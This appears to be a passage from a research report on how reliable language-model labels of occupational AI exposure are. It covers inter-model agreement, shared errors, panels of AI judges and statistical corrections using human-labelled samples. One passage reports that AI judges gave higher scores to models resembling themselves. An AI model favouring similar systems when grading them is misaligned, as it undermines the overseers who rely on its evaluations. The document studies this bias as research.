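Here *a* is the agreement at each level and *w* is the level's share. For the recovery test, the shares to use are those of the country-by-country labels (34.5%, 24.1%, 33.8% and 7.5%). Exact agreement is then 0.345 × 98% + 0.241 × 32% + 0.338 × 76% + 0.075 × 80%, or about 73%, compared with 71.5% in the sample. Agreement on exposed status falls only from 99.0% to 98.8%. The correction is small here because the level with the worst recovery makes up about a quarter of both the sample and the full list.

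The same step changes the relabelling result more:

| Mix of levels | Exact level | Exposed or not | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 48% | 75% | 95% |
| 250 per level | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| Country-by-country labels | 40% | 71% | 90% |

All three rows use the same models, prompt and agreement at each level. The last row is a projection, because nobody has tested whether the models would agree at these rates when the prompt names a country. If they did, 10% of labels would be two or more levels apart instead of 5%, mainly because level 0 is much more common in the country-by-country labels and gpt-5.4-mini moved a quarter of the level 0 tasks to level 2.

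After this adjustment, relabelling and rewording can be compared fairly. With equal numbers of tasks at each level and no country named, exposed status stayed the same for 74% of tasks after switching to gpt-5.4-mini and for 84% to 89% after rewording the prompt. The choice of model appears to matter more than the wording, at least for this pair of models and these three rewordings. Reweighting cannot make rationale recovery comparable with the other two, because the predictor was given Gemini's explanation.

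The rewording result needs the same correction, but that would require the agreement rate at each level. As an invented example, if the rates for levels 0 to 3 were 97%, 76%, 80% and 95%, agreement would average 87% in a sample with equal numbers of tasks at each level. It would be about 84% in the full list without countries, where levels 1 and 2 make up an estimated 67% of tasks instead of half.

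### Occupations that divide the models

The Atlas checks break disagreement down by level and by field, but not by occupation. The replication by Yin, Vu and Persico provides some examples for individual occupations. According to Northwestern University, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower. The four models also disagree about advertising managers and chief executives and, according to the Financial Times, about economists.

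All four are desk jobs, and two are in management. The pattern was similar in the British panel of nine models, where research managers and media professionals changed rank far more than labourers did. Accountants are the most informative example because the models disagree about their rank. Being more lenient about every job would not change the order, so the disagreement must come from how Claude and Gemini label accounting work in particular.

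One plausible reason is that these jobs, unlike bricklaying, combine documents that a language model can draft with decisions that someone has to answer for. A chief executive, for example, prepares reports but also negotiates contracts and appoints managers. A model will rate the job as highly exposed only if it gives more weight to the reports than to the decisions.

The evidence that disagreements concentrate in particular occupations is weak. Among hundreds of occupations rated by four models, a few will show wide gaps by chance, and an article will tend to pick striking examples. A researcher could check by randomly splitting each occupation's tasks into two halves and calculating the gap between the models in each. If the models differ on accountants' tasks in both halves, the disagreement is about accounting. If the gap appears in only one half, a few odd labels probably caused it.

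### Telling the causes apart

Two models can disagree about a task because they use different thresholds for applying the label, the task description is ambiguous, the label's definition is vague, or one of them made a mistake. Each cause needs a different remedy and tends to produce a different pattern of disagreement.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different calibration | One model gives the higher label in nearly all disagreements | Move one model's cut until both label the same share of tasks exposed, then recount on new tasks |
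| Ambiguous item | Each model changes its own label between runs | Supply a fuller description, or ask several people and see whether they split too |
| Vague definition | Each model repeats its own labels, but the models part at the same boundary | Replace the vague term with a measurable one and rerun both models |
| Plain error | One label contradicts the task text or the written definition | Have a person check it without knowing which model gave which label |

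**Calibration.** By the estimates above, a difference in strictness accounts for at most a third of the disagreements in the Atlas relabelling test. If two models ranked tasks identically and differed only in how strict they were, every changed label would change in the same direction. In this test, gpt-5.4-mini moved about 3,000 tasks from unexposed to exposed and about 1,500 the other way. Making it strict enough that both models labelled the same number of tasks exposed would change about 1,500 of its labels, which could remove at most 1,500 of the 4,500 disagreements.

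Calibration explains more of the disagreement in other studies than in the Atlas. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores in the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, but this barely changed the order of occupations. Differences in strictness account for much of the spread in Henseke and colleagues' British counts of highly exposed jobs. Percentile ranks correct for such differences, so they would help much less with the Atlas.

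Repeated runs help distinguish ambiguous tasks from those on which models consistently disagree. Suppose each model labels a task ten times. If Gemini labels it exposed six times and GPT four times, neither model labels it consistently, and a single run of each could easily produce a disagreement. If Gemini labels it exposed every time and GPT never does, the models do differ on that task.

Some of the ambiguity in the Atlas arises because Garg and colleagues gave the classifier short task titles that leave out the occupation. "Calculate costs for billings or commissions" could describe a clerk's routine work or a negotiation over an unusual contract. The step that wrote the titles also flagged those that were still too generic. Comparing agreement on flagged and unflagged titles would show how much vague titles contribute to disagreement, without new labels.

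Research on text annotation supports using instability to find doubtful items. In a 2026 study of natural language inference in Farsi, the least stable label was "neutral", used for pairs with neither implication nor contradiction. Items with unstable labels often had doubtful reference labels too. Level 1 in the Atlas is a similar middle category, between tasks that technology cannot help with and tasks where it would reduce labour. A researcher with money for only a few hundred human checks could reasonably start with the unstable items, but would then learn little about errors among the stable ones.

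Yin argues in IZA World of Labor that disagreement between models may reflect real uncertainty about what "AI exposure" means. But all four models received the same rubric, so this could explain their disagreements only where the rubric leaves terms open to interpretation, such as what counts as equal quality.

The Atlas leaves more room for this, because a model that reads its "nontrivial share" as a tenth of the task will label many more tasks exposed than one that reads it as a third. That would be consistent with the many disagreements between levels 1 and 2. To test this, both models could label the same tasks again with a number in the prompt, such as a quarter of the working time. If the disagreements between 1 and 2 shrink while those between 0 and 1 stay the same, the vague term was responsible.

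The same raters can also agree more on one question than on another. When seven models coded research claims, alpha was 0.66 on one question and 0.56 on another. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, averaging the scores of all fourteen models raised reliability to at least 0.95 even for human complementarity, the dimension on which single models were least reliable. So averaging can make the score for a loosely defined quality very repeatable without clarifying what it measures. Handling customer complaints scored high on both complementarity and exposure to language models, and a rater asked for one overall exposure score would have to decide which counts for more.

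Studies that define exposure differently will also disagree about occupations, without any of them being wrong. The Atlas includes robots and ordinary software in its definition, but not mere assistance. It gives software developers an average level of 1.26 across countries, below heavy-truck drivers at 1.36, although earlier research led Garg and colleagues to expect the opposite order. Among US occupations, its overall exposure correlates at only 0.22 with GPT-4's broadest scores from 2023. The correlation rises to 0.78 when Garg and colleagues use only exposure through the kinds of work that language models do, such as transforming information, which suggests that much of the gap came from the definitions. This increase is a little less impressive than it looks, because the Atlas's share of physical automation correlates with the same scores at −0.82, so almost any measure that separates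 desk work from manual work would correlate well with them.

The largest differences are a good place to look for plain errors. Gemini's label was 0 and gpt-5.4-mini's was 3 for perhaps a few dozen tasks, which one person could read in an afternoon. But correcting every label that differed by two or more levels would leave the 3,600 disagreements between levels 1 and 2, which affect the share of exposed tasks much more.

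Asking a model to reconsider is a poor way to find its errors. In a 2026 study of toxicity labels, nearly two-thirds of the errors that models made without examples in the prompt persisted despite attempts to correct them. A wrong label can therefore be very stable. Repeated runs will not distinguish a stable mistake from a defensible reading of a vague definition, so someone has to compare the label with the text.

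In the bioassay study, the official definition settled the disagreement over the malaria parasite, but exposure labels often lack a definition that precise. Reviewers of the Atlas's disagreements would therefore need a third option for tasks where the definition permits both labels. They should also see some tasks on which the models agreed, so that they do not assume every item is a hard case. If they often choose the third option, the definition needs more work before anyone pays for another model.

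## Whether agreement between models shows that the labels are right

Two language models may agree that a task is exposed because it really is, or because both learned from the same overconfident articles about office software. Relabelling with a second model cannot distinguish these cases. Henseke and colleagues include such shared errors in their model of ratings. Shared errors are a separate problem from the circularity that Yin and colleagues criticize.

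Suppose two raters each label 80% of tasks correctly as exposed or not exposed. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of tasks and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers always match, so every shared mistake raises agreement:

agreement = 1 − (A's error rate + B's error rate − 2 × share of tasks both get wrong)

The kappas below assume that half the tasks are exposed and that errors are equally common in both directions.

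| How the errors fall | Both wrong | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 68% | 0.36 | 94% |
| Half of each rater's errors are shared | 10% | 80% | 0.60 | 88% |
| All errors are shared | 20% | 100% | 1.00 | 80% |

Each rater is 80% accurate in every row. As kappa rises from 0.36 to 1, the labels the raters agree on become less likely to be correct. Adding a third rater of the same kind and taking the majority label would raise accuracy to about 90% in the first row but leave it at 80% in the last.

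The agreement rate does at least set a ceiling on the models' average accuracy. In the Atlas relabelling test, the two models disagreed about exposed status on 24.9% of tasks, and one of them must have been wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot be above 87.5%. If they were equally accurate and their errors were independent, it would be about 85%. If both were wrong on a fifth of all tasks, it would be only 68%, though they would still agree on 75.1% of tasks.

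### How often models make the same mistakes

Measuring shared error directly requires questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
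|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Choosing models from different companies reduces this overlap only slightly. After accounting for accuracy and other features, pairs from the same company matched more often by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Accuracy made a bigger difference than company on Helm, where the regression implies a match rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% for an average pair. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

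Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little else in common. The source of the overlap makes no difference to someone deciding whether to trust an agreed label. Mistakes in the answer key are a more serious problem, because two models that both gave the right answer would then be counted as sharing an error.

A third dataset is closer to task annotation. Twenty models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs, and the researchers labelled 450 of the pairs by hand. They measured a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human rating, and the errors of two models had an average correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how much error the models share, because the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings. If the human rating contained as much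 random error as each model's, two models with no error in common would still have a correlation of 0.5.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This method overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted their wrong answers as correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Using gpt-5.4-mini to grade Gemini's exposure labels would have the same flaw.

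### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Counting matching wrong answers doesn't work for exposed status, since two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that handles both kinds of question. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two models that are just as accurate but err independently:

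CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

Here *a* is the average probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which is close to its accuracy if the model is well calibrated. To calculate observed agreement on each question, the researchers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products, so a near-tie does not count as complete disagreement.

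In the 80% example, expected agreement is 68%, and CAPA is 0, 0.375 and 1 in the three rows. Cohen's kappa is 0.36 in the first row because it includes agreement that arises from both models often being right. CAPA adjusts for that agreement, but this requires an answer key, so nobody can calculate CAPA for exposure labels without first deciding which labels are correct.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, which fits the accuracy result from the leaderboards. They also had nine models judge other models' answers to 8,707 hard questions, and the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger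 Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

### How many independent opinions a panel holds

A larger panel helps much less when its members share errors. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

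In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those items were "contradiction" labels, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of the full set. All nine judges were right on 29% of items, so if their nine wrong answers matched each time, about 15% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were mistaken.

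*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. The researchers had predicted that errors would be more alike within a model family or prompt style than across them, but family and prompt style did not explain the shared errors. Using different models did make errors slightly less correlated. Two Qwen judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

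The problem also affects numerical scores. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough estimates of quantities. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.827, or at 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not clearly more similar within a model family than between families. Shared knowledge, the questions or a faulty answer key could have caused the correlation.

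None of these studies used exposure labels, so the amount of shared error in the Atlas is unknown. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, and one suggested cause was that they were reluctant to award top grades. In the Atlas relabelling test, gpt-5.4-mini used level 3 far less often than Gemini did, so these two models do not seem to share that reluctance.

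### Dell and Rambachan's argument

Garg and colleagues cite a warning in Dell and Rambachan's *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) that agreement can reflect shared errors. Dell and Rambachan point out that even a careful definition does not determine which model or prompt a researcher should use. Researchers often defend their choice by showing that other models give similar labels. That would be good evidence if the models made independent errors, but developers use similar architectures, train on overlapping text and tune their models towards similar preferred answers. Some models are even trained directly on another model's output. Models would therefore tend to agree whether or not they were applying the definition as the researcher intended.

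They also set out what would have to be true for agreement to be enough. By a classical result in statistics, three raters can reveal their own error rates without any answer key. Each must do better than chance, and their errors must be independent once the true label is fixed. In the simplest case, where the raters are equally accurate and err equally in both directions, the calculation is

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

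If two raters choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of items. Estimating their accuracy from that agreement, on the assumption that errors are independent, correctly gives 80%. When half of each rater's errors are shared, agreement rises to 80% and the same method gives 89%, although the raters are no more accurate. When all the errors are shared, the raters always agree and the method gives 100%.

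Dell and Rambachan suggest a way to use labels from several models without assuming that the models' errors are independent. The researcher sets a limit on how far the errors may overlap, based on fields where correct labels exist. The researcher then reports a range of possible results and a breakdown value, which is the amount of shared error that would overturn the conclusion.

In the Atlas relabelling test, by the estimates above, Gemini and gpt-5.4-mini agreed that about 56% of tasks were exposed and about 20% were unexposed, and they disagreed on the rest. If the labels they agree on are all correct, the true share of exposed tasks is between 56% and 80%, so most tasks are exposed whichever model is right about the disputed ones. But if more than about 6% of all tasks are ones that both models wrongly called exposed, exposed tasks may not be a majority. That margin is small, given that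 all nine judges in the panel described above were wrong on 5.1% of their items.

*JABER* (2026) applies a similar idea to checking labels one at a time. It estimates whether the current label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, and updates the two estimates together as new judgements come in. Several matching judgements therefore don't automatically decide whether the label is correct.

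### Models compared with people

Models often agree with each other more than people do, which could mean that they are more careful or that they share errors. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-5.1 classified each post's main claim as one of fact, value or policy, and marked whether each reply appealed to reason, emotion or credibility. GLM-5.2 relabelled everything, and two of the researchers labelled 100 items for each question.

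| Kappa between | Type of claim | Persuasion strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| The two people | 0.450 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 and each person | 0.454 and 0.683 | 0.570 and 0.735 |

These figures are possible without any shared errors. If raters make errors independently and spread them evenly across the wrong labels, the kappa between two raters is roughly the product of their quality scores, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under those assumptions, the kappas for the type of claim give scores of 0.83 for GPT-5.1, 0.82 for one person and 0.55 for the other. GLM-5.2 would need a score of about 0.9 to agree with GPT-5.1 as often as it did. So the models and one of the people may have been good at the task. But GLM-5.2 could also have a lower score and share some of GPT-5.1's mistakes, and the 100 human-labelled items cannot show which is true.

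The study's main task gives a clearer answer because its labels can be checked against an actual outcome. Eight models judged whether a reply would change the original poster's mind, and the posters had publicly marked the replies that did. The kappa between a model and the actual outcome was only 0.079 to 0.178, while the kappa between two models was 0.190 to 0.548. If the models' errors were independent, even two models as accurate as the best one would have a kappa of only about 0.03 with each other. The models clearly used some shared criteria for persuasiveness that did not match what persuaded these posters.

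That shared idea may still be partly reasonable. A good argument can fail to persuade one stubborn person, and the models had no information about the posters except what the posters had written. The Atlas's question about what typical employers would do is more like this task than like sorting claims, because a short task title doesn't contain the answer.

### The alternative annotator test

If people disagree too, a fairer standard may be whether a model does as well as one more person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a procedure:

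1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.
3. The model's score is the share of items on which it does at least as well as the person, and the person's score is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
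4. A statistical test checks whether the model's score is above the person's score minus an allowance, ε, for the cost and effort of human labelling.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model may replace human annotators if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose there are three people and 100 tasks. When compared with each person, the model does at least as well on 84 tasks, and the person does at least as well on 88. With an allowance of 0.15, the gap of 0.04 is small enough for the model to win each comparison (p is about 0.02, which is still significant after the correction). The model passes even though it does slightly worse than all three people, because the allowance accepts a small loss of quality in exchange for cheaper labels.

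Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some prompt. This is encouraging for annotation in general, but it is weak evidence that any particular model and prompt will pass, because trying many combinations gives more chances for one to pass.

The test measures how closely a model's labels match those of the other people, so it cannot detect a mistake that the people make too. It is also easier to pass when people agree poorly, because the left-out person then sets a low standard. The test also does not measure the direction of the errors. A model could pass even if nearly all its errors were unexposed tasks labeled as exposed, which would inflate the share of exposed tasks.

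### Whether there is one correct label

When informed people disagree about a label, some of them may be wrong, or the definition may allow more than one answer. Suppose 60% of competent readers would call a task exposed and 40% would not. Any single label would then match a randomly chosen reader's answer at most 60% of the time. Two models that both chose the majority label would agree with each other, but their agreement would not show that readers were split.

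Dell and Rambachan use "ground truth" to mean the label that comes from carefully applying a well-specified definition. They do not assume that people judge better than models. They prefer explicit criteria because other researchers can inspect and dispute them, which is impossible with a rule that exists only in a model's parameters. They treat persistent disagreement as a sign that the definition or the procedure needs refining.

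Part of the Atlas label is a forecast, and refining the definition helps less with that part. Two economists could accept the same definition and still disagree about whether typical employers in Burundi would cut the labour they use for billing. A third opinion would add little, because finding the correct answer, if there is one, would take evidence about firms.

### The Atlas against outside evidence

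Garg and colleagues compared their labels with other researchers' ratings and with data on technology use by people and firms. The figures for Claude use are standardized regression coefficients, and the others are Pearson correlations.

| Compared with | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* | 98 tasks | 0.752 |
| GPT-4 exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* | 18,739 tasks | 0.542 |
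| Robotics patents | 762 US occupations | 0.72 |
| Manufacturers' use of industrial robots | 23 European countries | 0.69 |
| Relative Claude use, by task | 1,137 tasks, 95 countries | 0.021 |
| Relative Claude use, by general activity | 34 activities, 95 countries | 0.193 |

The Atlas's scores correlate more strongly with human ratings than with GPT-4's, which is a mildly good sign because errors shared between models should raise the correlation with GPT-4. But the 98 tasks that people rated could be easier to rate. Garg and colleagues do not report the correlation between the Atlas and GPT-4 on those same 98 tasks, which would be the useful comparison. Both correlations also use a GDP-weighted average score across all 124 countries, so neither tests the label for a task in one particular country.

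The comparisons with robots are better protected against shared error, because the robot measures did not come from a language model's opinion. The patent measure correlated at 0.72 with the Atlas's exposure through physical machinery, but at only 0.05 with its overall exposure. A useful measure should show this pattern, agreeing more closely with related evidence than with unrelated evidence. A similar comparison for software failed, because software patents correlated at −0.14 with exposure through rule-based workflows. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the many software patents that describe industrial control systems, which is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

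Naming the country improved predictions in the survey of firms' technology. Country-specific scores reduced the typical prediction error by 12.6% compared with fixed industry scores, and the share of variation explained in left-out countries rose from 35% to 50%. But the fixed scores contained no information about the country, so part of the gain may only reflect which countries are richer. Adding GDP per capita to the fixed scores would have made the comparison stricter.

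European data on firms' use of AI provide a somewhat harder test, because the baseline included a measure of each country's readiness for AI. Adding the Atlas scores reduced the prediction error in 19 of 23 left-out countries, and by 7.6% overall. The improvement again came from broad differences between countries or sectors. After Garg and colleagues removed country and sector averages, the correlation between the scores and AI use was −0.30, so the scores did not identify which sectors in a given country made unusually heavy use of AI.

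The Atlas's exposure scores are very weakly associated with Claude use for single tasks. The comparisons test whether an activity makes up a larger share of Claude use in countries where the Atlas rates it as more exposed. The coefficient is 0.021 for single tasks, which means that the scores account for about 0.04% of the remaining variation in use. For general activities it is 0.193, or about 4% of the variation. Some of the weakness must come from the usage data, since a narrow task in a small country may appear in few conversations. Claude use is also a poor guide to exposure through robots or payroll software.

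All these checks give better results for broad groups because averaging cancels errors that go in opposite directions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 tasks are truly exposed, and a model misses 100 of them but wrongly marks 100 others as exposed. Its labels still give the correct share, 40%, so a comparison based on that share would show no error, even though a fifth of the individual labels are wrong.

Most of these checks would also miss a constant bias, such as Gemini overstating exposure by ten percentage points in every country. Such a shift does not change correlations, and fitting the prediction models to the data would adjust for it. The outside evidence therefore gives some support to the Atlas's ordering of countries and broad kinds of work, but it does not test whether the exposed share in China is 61.6% or 45%.

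## Whether human-labelled samples can protect a study's conclusions

Several models can share an error, so researchers often have people label a small sample as a check. If the sample is random, researchers can also use it to estimate the model's error and correct their results for it. How much this helps depends on how often the people and the model disagree, and on whether the people are right.

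### How often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how much uncorrected labels can harm a study's conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. They then used the 13 million labels in regressions that tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

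For each hypothesis, they compared the result from a model's labels with the result from human labels, which they treated as correct. The model's conclusion was wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none (a false positive), missed a difference that the human labels showed, or reversed the direction of one. The overall risk is the average of the false positive rate among hypotheses with no difference and the rate of missed or reversed results among the rest.

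| Labels from | Overall risk | False positive | Missed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Random guessing | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The smallest Llama model did barely better than random labels. Larger models missed and reversed fewer differences, but their false positive rate was no lower.

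Accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen with a simulation in which three annotators read patients' records for side effects of a drug whose true effect was 1.0. The first was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random, which gave an estimate of 0.62. The other two were right about 94% of the time, but one mostly missed side effects in treated patients, which gave an estimate of 0.37, and the other mostly missed them in untreated patients, which gave 1.43. An exposure study could have the same problem if a model overrated exposure mostly in well-paid jobs.

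Conclusions were least reliable near the 5% significance threshold. When a difference narrowly missed significance with human labels, model labels produced a significant one in close to 70% of cases. In the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, Dallas Card attributes this more to the fragility of the threshold than to language models. A check by Baumann and colleagues partly supports him. In roughly 34% to 42% of the wrong conclusions, the estimate from the model's labels was not statistically distinguishable from the human-label estimate.

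Card also doubts that the human labels were always better than a strong model's, and he questions some of the hypotheses. About half of all the hypotheses came from automatic splits of the data, such as long versus short texts or texts with and without a certain word. Few researchers would test them, and a text's length or wording could affect a model's label. He still accepts the main finding that a researcher can get widely varying results by changing the model or prompt.

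### What rewording contributed

By choosing the right model and prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference, hide 98.1% of the real differences and reverse 68.3% of them. These figures come from searching through all 18 models as well as the prompts, although the study's abstract suggests that a few paraphrases are enough to make almost anything significant. With only the seven best models, the false positive figure was 69.7%. Only 72 of the 199 prompts were paraphrases written for the study, and the results don't separate their effect from that of the other prompts.

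Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in wrong conclusions, which seems to contradict the first finding. However, the regression included only two prompt choices, whether the prompt gave examples and whether it was long or short. It had no term for paraphrasing, and all its predictors together explained only 15% of the variation.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to stop researchers from searching for a prompt that gives the result they want. Researchers would publish their prompts, settings and analysis, then run them on the first eligible model released afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two questions with known answers. The questions were how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably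 none) and whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. About 73% of the false results disappeared with the next model.

Chance could explain much of the second result. The sample had 100 pairs of days, and a result counted as false if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Random choices would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such results would disappear on a second try. The protocol is still useful because its purpose is to filter out chance results, but it can't catch an error that the next model also makes.

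### Correcting a share with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2023, removes the model's average error instead of trying to avoid it. For a share of exposed tasks, the simplest version is

corrected share = model's share in the full list + (people's share − model's share) in the sample

Because the sample is random, the model's share in it on average equals the model's share in the full list. However biased the model is, the two cancel, leaving the share people would have found if they had labelled everything.

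Suppose a model labels 40% of 10,000 tasks as exposed. In a random sample of 200 tasks, the model labels 38% as exposed and people label 30% as exposed. The model alone labels 12% of the sample as exposed, and people alone label 4% as exposed.

1. The corrected share is 40% + (30% − 38%), or 32%.
2. The human label minus the model's label is −1 for 12% of the sample, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.16 − 0.08², or 0.1536.
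3. Dividing by 200 gives 0.000768. The model's share in the full list adds 0.4 × 0.6 / 10,000, or 0.000024.
4. The square root of the total is 0.028, so the standard error is about 2.8 points.
5. With the 200 human labels alone, the estimate is 30% and the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 200, for a standard error of about 3.2 points.

The uncorrected estimate of 40% would have looked precise, with a standard error of only 0.5 points, but that standard error does not account for the model's labelling errors. The corrected 95% interval, about 26.5% to 37.5%, excludes 40%.

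The gain over human labels alone is small because people and the model disagree on 16% of the sample. The variance in step 2 is the disagreement rate minus a small term for the average gap, and the correction adds precision only if this variance is clearly below the 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) that applies to human labels alone. In this example, the 10,000 model labels add about as much precision as 65 extra human labels would. If the model flagged 4% of the sample that people did not, and people flagged 1% that the model did not, the standard error would be 1.6 points. If they disagreed on 25%, as often as the two models in the Atlas relabelling test, it would be about 3.5 points with the same 8-point gap, which is worse than ignoring the model. Labelling a million more tasks with the model would barely help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 comparisons.

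A refined version gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. The researcher can multiply every model label in the formula by a weight λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives a share of 31.2% with a standard error of 2.5 points. In theory, the best weight can't do worse than human labels alone, but the researcher has to estimate it. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only marginal gains where models' and people's preferences were weakly correlated. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probabilities instead of its single best label can also affect precision.

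Researchers can use the same arithmetic to plan a study. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human labels needed, which reduce to the usual ones if the model's labels are uninformative. In the example, a standard error of 2 points would require 525 labels using human labels only, or just over 300 with the weighted correction. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* instead suggests that experts label 5% to 10% of the corpus. For a project like the Atlas, that would mean at least 116,000 labels. This is far more than are needed to estimate a single global average, because precision depends mainly on the number of labels, not their share of the total.

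Correcting each country separately would be expensive, though. At 200 for each of 124 countries, the Atlas would need 24,800 labels from people who know those countries.

The method requires researchers to draw the sample at random from the full list and to use the same model, prompt and settings for both. They also shouldn't adjust the prompt on the tasks they later use for the correction, because the prompt would then fit those tasks unusually well and the correction would be too small.

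### Correcting a regression

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, extends the idea to regressions and to samples in which some items have a higher chance of selection. At its core is a corrected label for each item in the human sample:

corrected label = model's label + (human label − model's label) / probability of selection

All other items keep the model's label. (The full method first trains another model to improve the predictions.) In the example, each task had a 2% chance of selection, so each disagreement counts fifty times. The model alone flagged 24 tasks and people alone flagged 8. The corrected total is therefore 4,000 + 8 × 50 − 24 × 50, or 3,200, which is again 32% of 10,000.

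Individual corrected labels can take odd values, such as −49 or 50, but they are right on average, so a researcher can use them directly as the outcome of a regression. Exposure studies, however, usually use exposure to explain pay or employment. In that case, the researcher has to correct the sums that the regression uses, because inserting the corrected labels themselves would add a lot of noise to the explanatory variable and shrink the estimated effect.

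Researchers can also check more of the doubtful tasks, such as those near the threshold for being labelled exposed, as long as every task has a known, nonzero probability of selection.

### Which remedies worked

Baumann and colleagues tried 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones, without a correction, still produced false positives for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where there was no difference. Using 100 human labels and no model gave a rate of around 10%. Confidence-driven inference, a correction that concentrates human labels where the model is likely to be wrong, reduced the rate to the intended 5%, also with 100 human labels.

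However, corrected estimates missed or reversed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did. On average, using 1,000 human labels and discarding the model's worked best, reducing the overall risk to about 20%. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, since the reference results came from datasets of up to 10,000 texts and a smaller sample will miss some differences that a larger one can detect. When a model was used, choosing the one that performed best on the human sample reduced risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

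Card points out that it is surprising the corrections did worse than human labels alone, because in theory they should tend to do better. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found results closer to the theory, with both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning generally beating expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning usually had the lowest error, but on a misinformation dataset it was worse than both alternatives at every sample size, and the researchers could not find out why.

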